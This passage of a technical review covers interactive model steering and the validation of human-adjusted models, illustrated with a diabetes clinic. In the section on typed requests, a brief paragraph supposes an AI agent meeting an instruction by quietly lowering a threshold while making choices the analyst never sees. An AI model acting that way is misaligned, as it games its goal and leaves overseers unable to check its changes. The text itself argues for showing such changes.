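and redraws the scatterplot with them. The factor $L_{ij}$ is 1 for pairs the analyst left alone. For moved pairs it is *N*(*N* − 1) divided by the number of moved pairs, minus 1, where *N* is the number of cases. Without this factor, a few moved pairs would have almost no influence among thousands of others. With it, they count at least twice as much in total as all the rest.

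Take three patients and two features, age and blood sugar, both measured in standard deviations. Patient B differs from A by one unit of age, and C differs from A by one unit of blood sugar. Both weights start at 0.5. The analyst thinks A and B are more alike than the picture suggests, and drags B until it is half as far from A. With three cases and one moved pair, that pair gets a factor of 3 × 2 − 1 = 5, so the software minimises

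$$5\,(\theta_{age}-0.25)^2+(\theta_{sugar}-0.5)^2+(\theta_{age}+\theta_{sugar}-1)^2$$

The solution is a weight of 0.27 for age and 0.61 for blood sugar.

| Pair | Old distance | Requested distance | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The weight on blood sugar rose even though the analyst expressed no view about it. Giving age less weight moves B and C closer together, and the software partly makes up for this by giving blood sugar more. In a nearest-neighbour model, the new weights would change the predictions for every patient in the clinic, including those the analyst never looked at.

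Brown and colleagues tested the system on ten people using a dataset of 178 wines of three types. They added ten features of random numbers to the 13 real ones to see whether the weights of the useless features would fall. Those weights fell for all ten participants, who were satisfied with the picture after 4 to 12 rounds of dragging. However, the researchers had coloured each point by its true type and told people to move points of the same colour together, so the study tested whether the software can learn from correct gestures. A doctor looking at patient data without such colours would also have to know which patients belong together.

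Participants also found that moving just a few points had little effect. Pushing points apart works poorly because two points can approach each other in only one direction but can separate in many, and the software sometimes rearranged the whole picture in response. Brown and colleagues advise replacing this action with two rounds of moving each group towards points that are far from the other group.

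The weights also depend on what the analyst means by "alike". Brown and colleagues give the example of a researcher who first drags together people with similar social and economic backgrounds and later people with similar physiology. The researcher should use two separate sessions and keep two sets of weights, because switching between the two meanings within one session would produce a compromise that fitted neither.

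### Requesting a different confusion matrix

Sometimes the analyst knows which mistakes the model makes too often but not how to correct them. *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2010) presents ManiMatrix, a system that lets the analyst work directly on the confusion matrix. Each cell has an up arrow and a down arrow, which the analyst clicks to ask the software to raise or lower the number in that cell by one.

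ManiMatrix doesn't retrain the classifier. It keeps the probabilities that the classifier has already produced and changes how they turn into decisions. If $p_i$ is the probability that a patient belongs to class *i*, and $Cost_{ij}$ is the cost of putting a member of class *i* into class *j*, the expected cost of choosing class *j* is

$$Risk_j=\sum_i p_i\,Cost_{ij}$$

The software chooses the class with the lowest expected cost. With two classes, this is the threshold rule from the clinic's follow-up programme. With six classes, there are 36 costs, which are hard to set by hand.

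After a click, the software calculates a target for every case and measures how far the current decisions are from the targets. It changes the costs in the direction that reduces this distance fastest and searches for the step that changes the chosen cell by exactly one. If it finds no such step, it reports that the request isn't feasible. The analyst can also lock a cell with a preferred direction, for example to encourage more correct diagnoses of diabetes while reducing another number. This preference is only a hint, and the software may fail to satisfy it.

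Suppose the clinic's classifier sorts patients into healthy, prediabetic and diabetic, and every mistake costs 1. It gives a diabetic patient probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 for the three classes, and a prediabetic patient 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. It calls them both healthy. The analyst clicks the down arrow on the cell for diabetic patients whom the classifier called healthy.

Raising the cost of that mistake to 1.7, or lowering the cost of calling a healthy person diabetic to 0.55, would move the first patient out of the cell. The table shows how each change affects both patients.

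| Costs | Patient with diabetes | Patient with prediabetes |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes cost 1 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Calling a diabetic patient healthy costs 1.7 | Diabetic | Prediabetic |
| Calling a healthy patient diabetic costs 0.55 | Diabetic | Diabetic |

Both changes satisfy the analyst's request, but only the first makes the model classify the second patient correctly. ManiMatrix can alter all the costs at once, so it has many more changes to choose from. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions may fit a request, and their software chooses the one that changes the matrix least. Clicking down and then up may therefore not restore the original matrix, so they added an undo command.

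Sixteen people with machine learning experience tried to reach target matrices, either with ManiMatrix or by typing costs into a table. They averaged 104 seconds with ManiMatrix and 142 with the table, and got closer to the targets with ManiMatrix. With six classes instead of three, typing in costs took much longer, but using ManiMatrix did not. Participants still made about five infeasible requests per task, and sometimes stopped at a worse matrix than one they had already reached.

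The method can't add information that the classifier lacks. If a diabetic patient gets the same probabilities as a healthy one, no set of costs will separate them, and the analyst would need a better feature or a different model. The analyst can also easily click towards an attractive matrix without looking at the costs behind it. A doctor might accept that missing a case of diabetes is 1.7 times as bad as other mistakes, but the software should show this number so that someone can object to it.

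### Growing and pruning a tree

An analyst can directly change the rules of an interpretable model. *BaobabView* (van den Elzen and van Wijk, 2011) divides this work on a decision tree into growing, optimising and pruning.

To grow the tree, the analyst picks an end group that still mixes classes, chooses a feature and sets one or more cut points. The software can suggest all three, or grow a whole branch by itself. It bases its suggestions on a measure of how well a split separates the classes, such as Gini gain. For two classes, a group in which a share *p* of patients have diabetes has an impurity of 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if everyone belongs to the same class. The gain is the impurity of the original group minus the average impurity of the new groups, weighted by size.

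The clinic's first question divided 1,000 patients, of whom 120 developed diabetes, at a blood sugar of 5.6. This gave a group of 700 with 21 cases and a group of 300 with 99:

$$0.211-(0.7\times 0.058+0.3\times 0.442)=0.038$$

A doctor might prefer to cut at 6.1, where the World Health Organization's range for impaired fasting glucose begins, because colleagues already use that number. Suppose this leaves 44 cases among the 800 patients below the cut and 76 among the 200 above it. The gain falls slightly, to 0.034. The doctor can see the loss and decide whether a more familiar rule is worth it. An automatic program would not make this trade-off, because the data don't record how familiar a cut is to doctors.

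Moving this cut also sends 100 patients to the other branch. The question about body mass index now applies to 200 patients instead of 300, and 30 may no longer be the best cut. Someone has to check the questions further down or let the software regrow that branch.

Optimising covers changes like this one to existing questions. The analyst starts from the tree's mistakes, shown in the confusion matrix for the training data, finds the questions that led to them, and changes the feature or the cut. Van den Elzen and van Wijk point out that some mistakes are worse than others and that some measurements cost more to obtain. An analyst at the clinic could replace a question about a two-hour insulin test with one about fasting blood sugar, which is far cheaper to measure, and see how many more patients the tree misclassifies.

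Pruning removes questions that overfit the training data. The analyst sets some records aside before growing the tree, and the software shows, for each question, how accurate the tree would be on these records if the analyst removed everything below it. Pruning would probably remove the clinic's rule about 52-year-olds first seen in March. Because these records guide the pruning, the clinic needs a third set for the final evaluation.

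Earlier interactive tree builders mostly helped people grow decision trees. Van den Elzen and van Wijk argue that pruning and optimising matter as much, and that fully automatic pruning leaves out the expert's knowledge. A doctor might keep a branch for a rare condition even though it covers too few patients to improve the measured accuracy.

### Redrawing a curve

An analyst can also change an additive model directly, because each feature's effect is visible as a curve. GAM Changer is a tool for editing these curves in explainable boosting machines. The analyst selects part of a curve and moves it up or down, replaces it with a straight line, or makes it rise or fall steadily. The tool shows how each edit affects the model's performance and keeps a history so the analyst can undo edits.

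The software doesn't have to retrain anything. If the analyst raises the curve for feature *j* by an amount δ over some range, the log-odds of every patient in that range rise by δ and nobody else's prediction changes:

$$\log\frac{p_{new}}{1-p_{new}}=\log\frac{p_{old}}{1-p_{old}}+\delta(x_j)$$

The software can use isotonic regression to make a curve rise without dips, by averaging neighbouring sections that are in the wrong order. Suppose three successive age groups contain 100, 100 and 300 patients and add 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the log-odds. The last two values are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average, weighted by number of patients, which is 0.35.

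This works well when the odd shape is due to chance in a small sample. But the dip in risk that Krause and colleagues found at the average glucose level came from missing measurements. An analyst who knows that risk rises with glucose might replace such a dip with a straight line. If the line is 0.8 higher at that point, a patient's predicted risk rises from 10% to 20%. The new curve makes better medical sense, but if the patients without a measurement really do have a 10% risk, their predictions are now far too high. A separate feature recording whether glucose was measured would solve both problems, but the analyst can't add one by editing the curve.

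Correlated features cause another difficulty. Suppose the clinic's model uses both weight and body mass index, and has divided the effect of obesity between them. An analyst who flattens the curve for weight removes only part of that effect. Retraining the model without weight would probably make the curve for body mass index steeper to compensate, but the edit leaves that curve unchanged, so the model will understate the risk for heavy patients. Similarly, an analyst who flattens the curve for race to stop a model from using it may remove only part of its effect, because other features may still carry much of the same information.

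### Typed requests and AI agents

Before 2022, people used the systems surveyed by Xing and colleagues almost entirely through graphical controls, and occasionally through programming. Typed instructions then spread quickly. The survey lists 20 recent systems that accept them, often alongside charts and buttons. Most come from work on language or content generation.

In many of these systems, the analyst changes the instructions given to a trained language model but leaves the model unchanged. A doctor who uses one to sort referral letters might add "ignore diabetes in relatives" after it flags a letter that mentions diabetes in a patient's mother. Like a new label, this instruction can change the prediction for every letter. Xing and colleagues found that the interfaces give people little help with writing instructions. Most provide a text box and the output, but don't compare different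 wordings or show which words made a difference. They also found no system that connects work on instructions with work on training, even though an instruction that keeps failing may point to examples the model should learn from.

Typed requests can also steer the clinic's risk model. Suppose an analyst writes, "The model misses too many young patients." The software could respond in several ways:

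- Lower the decision threshold for patients under 40. It would then catch more of them, with more false alarms, but its ranking of patients by risk would stay the same.
- Give young patients more weight in training. This could change the predictions for everyone, including people of 70.
- Add an interaction between age and parental diabetes. This would use the fact that parental diabetes matters far more among the clinic's younger patients.

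A doctor would probably want the last of these, but the sentence could describe all three. With graphical controls, an analyst can make only the changes that the developers of the controls thought of. An analyst can type a request for any change, but the program that interprets the request decides which change to make.

An AI agent that can write and run code can also make the change, retrain the model and report the result. This could help with work that people currently do outside the interface. People did such work in 23 of the surveyed papers, setting parameters in 13 and writing code in 11. Xing and colleagues suggest building small code editors into the interface, or templates for common changes such as adding a layer to a neural network, but an agent could write the code without a template.

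The agent would make many choices that the analyst never sees, such as which patients count as young and how to fill in a missing family history. If its only instruction is to miss fewer young patients, it can easily succeed by lowering the threshold. The agent would be safer if, before applying a change, it stated the change in terms the analyst can check ("lower the threshold from 0.10 to 0.06 for patients under 40") and listed the patients whose classification would change.

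### When one action fits many models

With most of these interfaces, the analyst's action leaves something open, and something other than the analyst's intention has to settle it.

| Action | What it leaves open | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a letter | Which words justify the label | The training method and the other labels |
| Dragging two patients together | Which features make them alike | The other distances and the solver |
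| Lowering a cell of the confusion matrix | Which costs to change | A preference for small changes |
| Moving a cut in a tree | Whether later questions still make sense | The analyst, or the software if it regrows the branch |
| Redrawing a curve | Whether related curves should change too | Nothing, so they stay as they are |
| Typing a request | Which part of the model to change | The program that interprets the request |

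The Dis-Function example shows how arbitrary the choice can be. Suppose that patients A and B differ by one unit of body mass index as well as one unit of age, while C still differs from A only in blood sugar. The three weights start at 0.33 each, and the analyst again drags B until it is half as far from A. The best solution reduces the combined weight of age and body mass index from 0.67 to 0.36. But any two patients who differ in age differ equally in body mass index, so every way of dividing the 0.36 fits the action equally well. The analyst may have meant that age doesn't matter, but a solver that starts from equal weights will reduce both to 0.18.

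All these solutions produce the same layout on the screen because they give the same distances between the three patients. They will give different distances for new patients, and the analyst may be pleased with the new layout without realising that body mass index now counts for much less. With hundreds of patients, other pairs would usually help to distinguish the effects of the two features to some extent. If the features are strongly correlated, however, there are few such pairs and the problem remains.

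Making the smallest model change that satisfies a correction is a sensible default because it preserves the behaviour the analyst was already happy with. It is wrong when the analyst has noticed one example of a general fault. A doctor who corrects the prediction for one young patient with a diabetic parent may want the model to treat all such patients differently, but the smallest change might affect only that patient.

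The type of model can also be wrong. Das, Cashman and colleagues point out in *BEAMES* that most tools let people steer a single model, which may be a poor choice for the data or the question. If the clinic's model has one curve per feature and no terms for pairs of features, no adjustment can make parental diabetes matter more for the young than for the old. BEAMES therefore steers several regression models, which the analyst can inspect and choose between.

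Interfaces can make a wrong interpretation easier to notice. Dis-Function displays the feature weights as a bar chart, so an analyst who meant to discount only age could see that the weight for body mass index had fallen too. ManiMatrix colours the cells that have changed. Twelve of its sixteen users said this helped, although it had no measurable effect on their speed or success. A record of earlier versions lets the analyst return to one of them, but only about 15 of the papers surveyed by Xing and colleagues describe a way to save or manage versions.

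The software could find out what the analyst meant, which none of these displays reveals, by asking directly about a case on which the candidate models disagree. In the three-patient example, it could invent a patient D, identical to A except for one more unit of body mass index, and ask whether the two are alike. If the analyst says D is clearly different, the 0.36 is mostly due to body mass index, and the software can lower the weight of age without guessing.

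## Validating a model that people have adjusted

After an analyst has corrected labels, moved cut points and redrawn curves, the clinic needs to know whether the adjusted model performs better on new patients. The clinic can test the model on held-out data, but if the analyst used the held-out score to choose among adjustments, the highest score is partly due to luck.

### The best of 20 scores

Suppose a model is right for 80% of the patients it might ever meet, and the analyst tests it on 200 held-out patients. The standard error, which is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is

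$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}\approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. A single test could easily show 78% or 83%, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose the analyst tries 20 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the centre, so the best configuration will score about 1.87 × 2.8 = 5.3 points too high. The analyst will then report an accuracy of about 85% for a model that will be right 80% of the time at the clinic.

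The table gives the average overstatement, in percentage points, for other numbers of attempts and held-out cases.

| Configurations tried | 200 cases | 800 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

In practice, the 20 configurations will mostly be small variations on one model and will fail on many of the same patients. If the held-out sample contains many easy patients, all 20 scores rise together, and picking the highest doesn't add to this shared rise. The scores differ only because of patients whom some configurations get right and others get wrong. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Two independent models with 80% accuracy would be both right or both wrong for 68% of patients. If that figure is 92% for each pair of the analyst's configurations, ρ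 is 0.75 and the overstatement falls by half, to 2.6 points.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the formula above, this much similarity would reduce the overstatement by a little over a third.

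### Adjustments guided by earlier results

People usually decide what to try next after seeing the last result, which can cause much worse overfitting than choosing all 20 configurations in advance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who uses held-out data to choose features. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features unrelated to the yes/no outcome, so no model could truly be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst kept the features whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both sets and wasn't tiny in either. The 500 of these with the strongest training correlations then voted on each case. This model scored over 63% on the held-out data because each feature was slightly correlated with the held-out outcomes by accident, and the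 vote combined these small correlations. Cross-validation, which rotates the cases used for testing, would not have fixed this, because the analyst would still have chosen the features and tested the final model on the same data.

Tuning a model on the test set often does less damage in practice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, using 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 random configurations and chose the best one twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set. On the two image benchmarks, choosing by test score gained nothing in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because the same configuration had the best score on both sets. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark that they report in most detail, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary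 variation between runs. The ranking of models barely changed as long as they had all been tuned in the same way.

This is good evidence that the 5.3 points are close to a worst case. Random configurations differ in real quality, so the best one tends to score highest on any test set, but an analyst choosing between nearly equal versions at the end of a long session is closer to the worst case. A gain smaller than the variation between runs can still matter, because random variation averages out over many studies, while this error always makes the model look better.

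Interfaces that show more than one score carry a larger risk of overfitting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a study of over 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. One explanation is that competitors mostly respond to new records on a single score. Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can fail when people see several criteria, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and merging those that the feedback favoured. The attack sometimes produced a false winner, a model that came first on the reused data but not on fresh data. This happened in 49% of trials when the feedback showed only new overall records, and in 95% when it also showed results on separate tasks. The attack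 used up to 32,768 submissions, which no analyst would make by hand, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

Visual analytics often gives the analyst even more detailed feedback by showing individual errors. If the model gets 40 of the 200 held-out patients wrong, the analyst can look at five of them, add a rule that fits them, and raise held-out accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in one step, whether or not the rule helps other patients.

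### Using the same data twice

An analyst can also overfit a model without seeing a held-out score. Suppose a chart of the training data shows more diabetes among patients first seen in March. The analyst thinks of a plausible reason, perhaps weight gained over the winter, and marks the month as relevant. The program treats this as expert knowledge and gives the month more weight. But the analyst got the idea from the same records the program was trained on, so the model counts the same chance pattern twice. *Orbit*, a 2024 paper on designing ranking systems, cites a related "local decision pitfall", in which people who select features generalise too much from a single observation.

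Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data and propose a way to correct it. Their program predicts star ratings from the words in product reviews. It shows the user the probability *m*, estimated from the training data, that a word is relevant to the rating, and asks for the user's own estimate *f*. The correction assumes that the user has combined the displayed probability with what they already knew, following Bayes' theorem. The program can then recover the user's own contribution by dividing the odds:

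$$\text{user's own evidence}=\frac{f/(1-f)}{m/(1-m)}$$

If the program shows 80% and the user also answers 80%, the ratio is 1, so the user has added nothing. A program that treated the answer as independent evidence would multiply odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1 and arrive at a probability of 94%. The table shows the result of three answers for one word considered on its own.

| User's answer after seeing 80% | Treated as independent | With the user model |
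|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |

In the first row, the user clearly doubts the displayed figure, but the uncorrected program treats 50% as no opinion and doesn't change its estimate.

Daee and colleagues tested the method with 48 students and researchers and analysed the results from 45 of them. The program had only 500 reviews of kitchen products to learn from and 824 possible keywords, 70 of which participants rated for relevance. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the program's own estimates for the other 22. The table shows the mean squared error on 4,649 other reviews.

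| Use of feedback | Sliders start at zero | Sliders start at the program's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Treated as independent | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| With the user model | – | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people. Their feedback reduced the error by 5.0% without the correction and by 7.1% with it, so double use had made the feedback less useful but not harmful.

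The evidence on how people responded to the displayed estimates is less clear. Users' answers had an average correlation of 0.46 with the program's estimates when they could see them and 0.33 when they couldn't. The correction reduced the 0.46 to −0.02, which Daee and colleagues count as a success. But people who never saw the estimates still partly agreed with them, presumably because people already know that "disappointed" matters in a review. A perfect correction should have kept that agreement, so this one may have removed some real knowledge. Users also don't follow Bayes' theorem exactly. The program can't distinguish someone who leaves a slider near its starting point out of laziness from someone who has considered the estimate and agrees with it.

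### False findings from visual exploration

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often the patterns people see in charts are accidental. They used artificial data, for which they knew the right answers. Zgraggen's dissertation, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), gives the details.

The 28 participants were students who had taken at least introductory statistics. Each had up to 15 minutes to explore 300 or 1,000 invented records about shoppers or sleepers, using linked bar charts and heatmaps, and wrote down any observations they considered reliable. The software generated a new dataset for each person. It paired the features at random and made the two in each pair correlated, while features from different pairs were unrelated.

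The participants reported 155 findings. On average, 37.5% of a participant's findings were correct. Among positive claims, such as "age and purchase amount are correlated", 73.8% were false. Claims that there was no relationship were nearly always correct. Participants who rated their statistical background more highly did not do significantly better.

These percentages depend on how many real patterns the data contained. The shopping data had 12 features, which form 66 pairs, and only six of those pairs were related. Someone who picked a pair at random and claimed it was related would have been wrong 91% of the time. In a dataset with more real relationships, the same people would have made fewer false claims.

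Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object in *Odds and Insights* that participants also had no reason to be cautious, because they weren't penalised for false findings, and that the charts didn't show uncertainty. They cite another study in which people answered specific questions about data and were wrong at most 25% of the time. In their own experiment, 180 people looked at 12, 16 or 20 charts at once and decided which regions were profitable on average. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in a region. Participants gained 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 for wrongly doing so, and those who scored well enough received a bonus. This scoring rewarded keeping false findings below 25%.

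When charts showed the estimated average with an uncertainty interval, 39% of findings were false, compared with 34% when they showed the average with a full probability curve. People who saw only the individual stores did worse than a simple statistical test that did not correct for the number of charts. Even with the better displays, participants did not become stricter as the number of charts rose from 12 to 20, although more charts make false findings more likely to arise by chance. Only two of the 180 participants described adjusting for this in advance.

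A false finding can add a bad feature or an unnecessary rule to a predictive model. It can also misdirect later work. One participant in Zgraggen's study wrongly concluded that falling asleep faster improves sleep quality, then spent the rest of the session looking for what affects how fast people fall asleep.

### Prior beliefs and prejudice

Beliefs the analyst held before seeing any data can enter a model in the same way. Suppose an analyst assumes that people from one neighbourhood neglect their health, notices four of them with diabetes on a map, and tells the program that the neighbourhood matters. The user model would subtract the influence of the map but treat everything else as knowledge, because it cannot distinguish a prejudice from a doctor's experience.

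Held-out data will catch some of these beliefs, because accidental patterns tend to disappear in new records. If the neighbourhood has nothing to do with diabetes, the change will tend to lower the score. But if the clinic's doctors share the belief, they may have tested people from that neighbourhood more often and so recorded more diabetes there. The held-out records will then contain the same excess, and the change will raise the score.

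Interaction logs offer another check, because the software can record which patients an analyst opens, filters out or relabels. A fifth of the clinic's training patients are under 40. If an analyst opens 40 records and only two belong to people under 40, the software can calculate that the chance of a random selection including two or fewer is below 1%, and warn the analyst. The log can't show the reason, which may be that the analyst was checking a fault that affects only older patients. An analyst who opens a balanced selection can still judge one group more harshly.

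Logs also omit comparisons that people make by eye. To recover these, Zgraggen recorded participants' screens, speech and eye movements, then watched each recording with the participant and asked what they had been looking for. This uncovered 620 comparisons that nobody had written down, about 22 per person. In a preliminary attempt to automate part of this, a program classified people's spoken claims into five kinds, such as a difference in averages or a correlation, with 68% accuracy.

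### Keeping a final test set

The simplest remedy is to set some records aside until the model is finished, then test it on them once. A single test gives only one score, so people can't pick the highest of several.

In Zgraggen's experiment, statistical tests of individual findings on the data that participants had explored removed most of the false findings, but 11% of those that passed were still false. Tests on a fresh dataset reduced this to about 5%. The statistician John Tukey had warned decades earlier that treating exploratory findings as confirmed is "destructively foolish", as Pu and Kay (2018) recall in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*.

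Zgraggen could generate as much new data as he liked, but the clinic has only 1,250 records. If it keeps 250 for tuning and 250 for the final test, 750 remain for training. The final test set will contain about 30 people who developed diabetes. If the model identifies nine of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Splitting the data also makes real patterns harder to confirm. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, halving the number of cases lowers that chance to about 50%.

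The final set can be used only once. If the model does badly and the analyst tries to improve it, the clinic needs new records for the next test.

### Limiting access to the score

The clinic could instead let the analyst consult the held-out data repeatedly but limit what each check reveals. Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which compares each submitted model's training and held-out scores. If the scores are close, the analyst sees only the training score. Otherwise, the software returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

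With a threshold of 4 points, this prevented the overfitting in Dwork and colleagues' simulation with random features. When they added 20 features that were related to the outcome, the analyst still found a good model. But they had 10,000 held-out cases. With 200, the held-out score would differ from the true accuracy by more than 4 points about 16% of the time by chance alone, so even an analyst who isn't overfitting would use up the budget. Under the formula for the formal guarantee, answering 20 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million held-out cases, though they did not intend the formula's settings for direct use.

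The Ladder method publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Other methods give only yes-or-no answers, as in *The Generic Holdout* (2018), or keep an error budget for all the decisions that could follow, as in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026).

Yes-or-no answers help because they reveal only a limited amount about the held-out data. Twenty answers can form over a million different sequences, but only 211 if at most two are "yes". An argument by Dwork and colleagues implies that the analyst's next model is then at most 211 times as likely to pass a check by luck as a model chosen in advance. To keep this risk below 5% with 200 held-out cases, the clinic would have to require a score about 10 points above the old accuracy of 80%, instead of about 5 points for a single check, so it would miss small real improvements.

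The analyst also loses the detailed error displays for those cases, which were the reason for using visual analytics. The clinic could provide these displays for a separate set of records, but that again leaves less data for training.

### Recording every comparison

If the analyst records each hypothesis, a statistical correction can allow for the number of attempts. Such corrections use each finding's *p*-value, which is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there is no real effect. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common correction, orders the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th of *k* with 0.05 × *i*/*k*. If an analyst reports five findings and only one is real, that one needs a *p*-value of 0.01 or less. If the analyst made 28 comparisons in total, about the average in Zgraggen's study, the threshold falls to 0.0018.

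When Zgraggen included the 620 unreported comparisons in the correction, about 5% of the confirmed findings were false, similar to the rate with a fresh dataset. The correction required no new data, but reconstructing the comparisons took far more work than a clinic would do routinely. Zgraggen also built an interface that forms hypotheses automatically when a user filters a chart and shows the remaining error budget in a gauge. Because its rules are simple, the interface can misidentify what the user was comparing. Users can also make many comparisons within a single chart, so *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) considers comparisons both within and between views.

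### Comparing a chart with random ones

A null plot shows what a chart would look like if there were no real pattern. Suppose an analyst thinks that parental diabetes matters more for younger patients. The software can make 19 null plots by shuffling the diabetes outcomes among the patients and redrawing the chart each time. A colleague who hasn't seen the original chart then tries to pick it out from the 20 charts. If there is no real pattern, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right one.

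An easier exercise is to look only at shuffled charts first, to learn how convincing random patterns can be. Zgraggen calls this the "Rorschach protocol", and cites research in which people's visual judgements performed about as well as statistical tests under certain protocols.

Null plots take time and need a fresh viewer for each finding. They also don't account for the charts that the analyst looked at and rejected beforehand. If the analyst tests 20 chance patterns, about one will pass. The shuffling has to match the question. Shuffling outcomes among all patients removes every relationship with diabetes, so the colleague might recognise the real chart just because diabetes is more common in older patients. To test whether parental diabetes matters more for the young, the software would have to preserve the overall effects of age and parental diabetes in the random charts, which takes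 a statistical model and more expertise.

### Testing on future patients

In a prospective trial, the clinic freezes the model and tests it on patients who arrive later. This can reveal changes that no way of splitting old records would show, such as the pandemic during which Google's first flu model failed. A prospective trial is also a useful check on evaluations of the interfaces, since Subramonyam and Hullman found that these evaluations commonly relied on well-known datasets and the same few experts who had helped develop the interfaces.

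The clinic can first record predictions without showing them to doctors, so that the predictions don't influence treatment. It would then have to compare doctors' decisions with and without the adjusted model to find out whether the predictions help. If doctors make the right decision for 80% of patients without the model and 85% with it, the clinic needs about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The clinic must also wait five years for the outcomes if the model predicts diabetes within five years. If the analyst adjusts the model during that time, the result will describe a version the clinic no longer uses.

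## Whether analysts' input makes models more accurate

A prospective trial shows how well an adjusted model works, but not whether the adjustments helped. Testing that requires comparing the model with an unadjusted one built from the same data. Developers of visual analytics systems seldom make this comparison, and when they do, the two models often perform similarly. In the INFUSE case study, for example, features chosen by a person did slightly better than the best automatically chosen set with one type of model and slightly worse with another.

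### Hand-built trees against automatic ones

Tam, Kothari and Chen (2016), in *An Analysis of Machine- and Human-Analytics in Classification*, compared a person with two standard programs at identifying types of chart. They collected 196 chart images from the internet, 49 each of bubble charts, treemaps, bar graphs and parallel-coordinates plots. Software described each image by 222 features, such as its height, its background colour and the distribution of circles in it. The person and the programs then each built decision trees to classify the images.

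One of the programs, C4.5, chooses questions by information gain. It first measures how mixed a group of images is by its entropy, in bits:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the group that belongs to class *k*. A group of 40 images with 10 of each type has an entropy of 2 bits, and a group with only one type has an entropy of 0. The gain is then calculated like BaobabView's Gini gain, with entropy in place of impurity:

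$$\text{Gain}=H(D)-\sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,H(D_i)$$

A question that separates the bubble charts and treemaps from everything else leaves two groups with an entropy of 1 bit each, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A question that separates only the bubble charts leaves 30 images of three types, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58 = 0.81 bits. C4.5 then divides the gain by the entropy of the group sizes, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.81 bits for a split into a quarter and three quarters, so both questions get a ratio of 1. The other program, CART, uses a different measure of how well a question separates the classes.

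The person was an image-processing researcher with eight months' experience of visual analytics. They used a parallel-coordinates plot of all 222 features, with the images coloured by type. Looking through so many axes was exhausting, so the software sorted them by C4.5's scores. The researcher typically examined 5 to 20 axes before choosing one, and almost always moved the cut that C4.5 suggested.

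The team repeated the comparison with three training sets. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of correctly classified test images.

| Training set | Hand-built tree | C4.5 | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (136 images) | 42 of 60 (70.0%) | 41 of 60 (68.3%) | 41 of 60 (68.3%) |
| Small (60 images) | 94 of 136 (69.1%) | 85 of 136 (62.5%) | 90 of 136 (66.2%) |
| Skewed (large set without 60% of its bubble charts) | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 37 of 60 (61.7%) | 31 of 60 (51.7%) |

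Tam and colleagues conclude that human input helps most when the training data are sparse or biased. They suggest several reasons, based partly on an earlier project in which a different researcher built a decision tree to recognise four facial expressions in 68 videos. Both researchers avoided features with outliers, thought ahead to the next question, and placed cuts halfway between classes to leave room for new cases. They also used their knowledge of the subject. The researcher classifying expressions knew that a smile widens the mouth and curves the lips but leaves the brows still, and chose features for all three. The researcher classifying charts knew that bubble charts have circles clustered around the centre, and often picked features that measured this.

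### How much of the difference could be luck

With the large training set, the hand-built tree classified one more image correctly than either program. Its AUC, a measure of ranking quality, was slightly lower than CART's with both the large and the small training sets.

The other gaps are larger, but most could easily be due to chance. When two trees classify the same images, only the images they disagree on are evidence of which is better. With the skewed training set, the hand-built tree classified six more images correctly than C4.5. If it was right about six images that C4.5 got wrong, and C4.5 was right about none that it got wrong, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if those counts were seven and one, two equally good trees would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. With the small training set, the nine-image lead over C4.5 would be convincing only if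 the trees disagreed on no more than 17 of the 136 images. Trees that make this many mistakes and use different features would probably disagree on far more.

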